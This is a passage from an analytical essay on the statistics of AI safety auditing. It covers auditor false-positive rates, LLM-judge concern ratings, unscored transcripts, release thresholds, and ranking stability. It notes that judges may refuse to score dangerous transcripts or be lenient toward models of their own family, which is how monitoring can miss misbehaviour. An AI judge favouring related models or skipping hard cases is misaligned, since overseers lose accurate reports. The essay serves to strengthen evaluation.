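Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim is true only if the auditors' error rates stay the same on new logs. Suppose 1% of logs contain misbehaviour, and the auditor catches 90% of it with a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 5.85% of logs, and correcting for the known error rates gives the true 1%. If the false-positive rate on new logs is 4% instead,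 it flags 4.86%, and the same correction gives −0.2%. Because such a small change can make the estimate useless, people would still need to check a sample of the new logs.

MALT can't supply the missing base rate either. METR warns that the frequency of MALT's labels isn't a meaningful measure of how often models misbehave, because of how METR chose the tasks and runs.

### Comparing mean ratings of 2.3 and 1.9

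Suppose a team runs 200 simulated conversations with each of two models and asks a judge to rate every transcript for concern from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). Model A averages 2.3 over all 200. Model B averages 1.9 over 180, because the judge refused to score the other 20. The company releases only models with a mean of 2.0 or lower, so B passes and A fails.

If the judge had scored everything, the gap between the two averages would have three parts:

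$$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score that careful human reviewers would give a model over many such conversations, and $b$ is the judge's average error on that model's transcripts.

The noise comes from the choice of conversations and from the judge's own inconsistency. If each model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin on the gap is

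$$1.96 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{180}} = 0.30$$

The gap of 0.4 therefore has an interval from 0.1 to 0.7, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it. Rerunning the judge wouldn't narrow the interval much. If the judge's scores for the same transcript have a standard deviation of 0.5, that variation accounts for only 0.25 of the total variance of 2.25, and averaging many reruns would reduce the margin of error from 0.30 to 0.28.

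The calculation assumes 200 separate scenarios. If the team had run 20 scenarios ten times each, and ratings from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 0.58 and the interval would include zero.

If the judge makes the same error on both models, the gap between their scores is still correct, but the error affects how each score compares with the limit. If the judge rates everything 0.5 too high, the true means are 1.8 and 1.4. A is still worse than B by 0.4, but both models should pass.

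An error that differs between the models changes the gap between their mean scores. If the judge rates A 0.3 too high and B 0.1 too low, both true means are 2.0 and there is no gap. This could happen if the judge is more lenient with B because they belong to the same model family, or if A writes longer replies that give the judge more to object to. The team can measure the difference in error by having people rate a random sample of each model's transcripts. If the differences between human and judge ratings have a standard deviation of 1, people would have to rate about 190 transcripts per model to measure the difference in error to within 0.2 points. That is nearly all of the 200 conversations per model, so they might as well rate every one.

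The unscored transcripts could also change the result. B's 180 scores add up to 342. The missing 20 would need to average at least 5.9 for B to be as bad as A, but an average above 2.9 would put B over the release limit. That is quite possible because a judge is more likely to refuse a transcript full of dangerous material than a harmless one, and 20 transcripts are few enough for a person to read.

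The obvious way to make a comparison less uncertain is to run more conversations. The table shows the effect of doing so if the judge's errors and the share of refusals stay the same.

| Conversations per model | Margin from noise | Gap due to judge error | Range of B's possible means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.30 | 0.4 | 1.81 to 2.71 |
| 2,000 | ±0.10 | 0.4 | 1.81 to 2.71 |
| 20,000 | ±0.03 | 0.4 | 1.81 to 2.71 |

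Scoring more conversations averages out random noise but doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors. A judge that is too harsh on model A will still be too harsh in a larger sample, and one that refuses a tenth of model B's transcripts will leave 2,000 blanks in 20,000 conversations, up from 20 in 200. With 20,000 conversations, the team would report a gap between 0.37 and 0.43, even though the true gap could be zero.

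Gaps can also arise before scoring. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, which no check of the searched transcripts could have revealed.

### When the order is enough

People who use these ratings can reply that a 2.3 doesn't have to mean anything as long as worse models get higher ratings, and there is some evidence that they do. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score the criteria one at a time instead of all together, the numbers changed a lot but the models stayed in the same order. Bloom ranked four Claude models for bias in their own favour in the same order as an earlier system card, although the values differed. A random order would match one time in 24, but Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom example transcripts that mirrored the earlier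 test, so the two results aren't independent. The Mythos Preview audit also found consistent trends with two investigator models.

Comparisons may also be harder to game than ratings. Rosu and Wang's auditor invented fewer findings when a judge compared two of its investigations instead of scoring each one. To keep false positives low, they also had to include models with nothing to find.

Most of this evidence shows that rankings are stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if every judge has the same preference. A better test would use models whose correct order is known. A team could plant a behaviour at several strengths, in models from different families, and check whether the ratings rank them correctly. Bloom's tests with quirks are a start, but they only compare a model that has a behaviour with one that mostly doesn't. System cards use ratings to detect "slight" differences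 between successive models, which is much harder. If a team can't plant the behaviour, people can compare pairs of transcripts without knowing which model produced each one, but they need to agree with each other more than the researchers in *TASTE* did at first.

Ratings used to choose which transcripts people read only need to put the worst ones near the top of the list, even if the absolute values are meaningless. Reviewers who read the top 100 of 10,000 transcripts and find 40 serious cases have saved time. To estimate how many they missed, they also need to read a random sample of the other 9,900. If they read 200 of those and find no serious cases, up to 1.5% of the rest could still be serious, which is almost 150 cases. They would have to read about 740 without finding one to be fairly confident that they had caught at least half of the serious cases.
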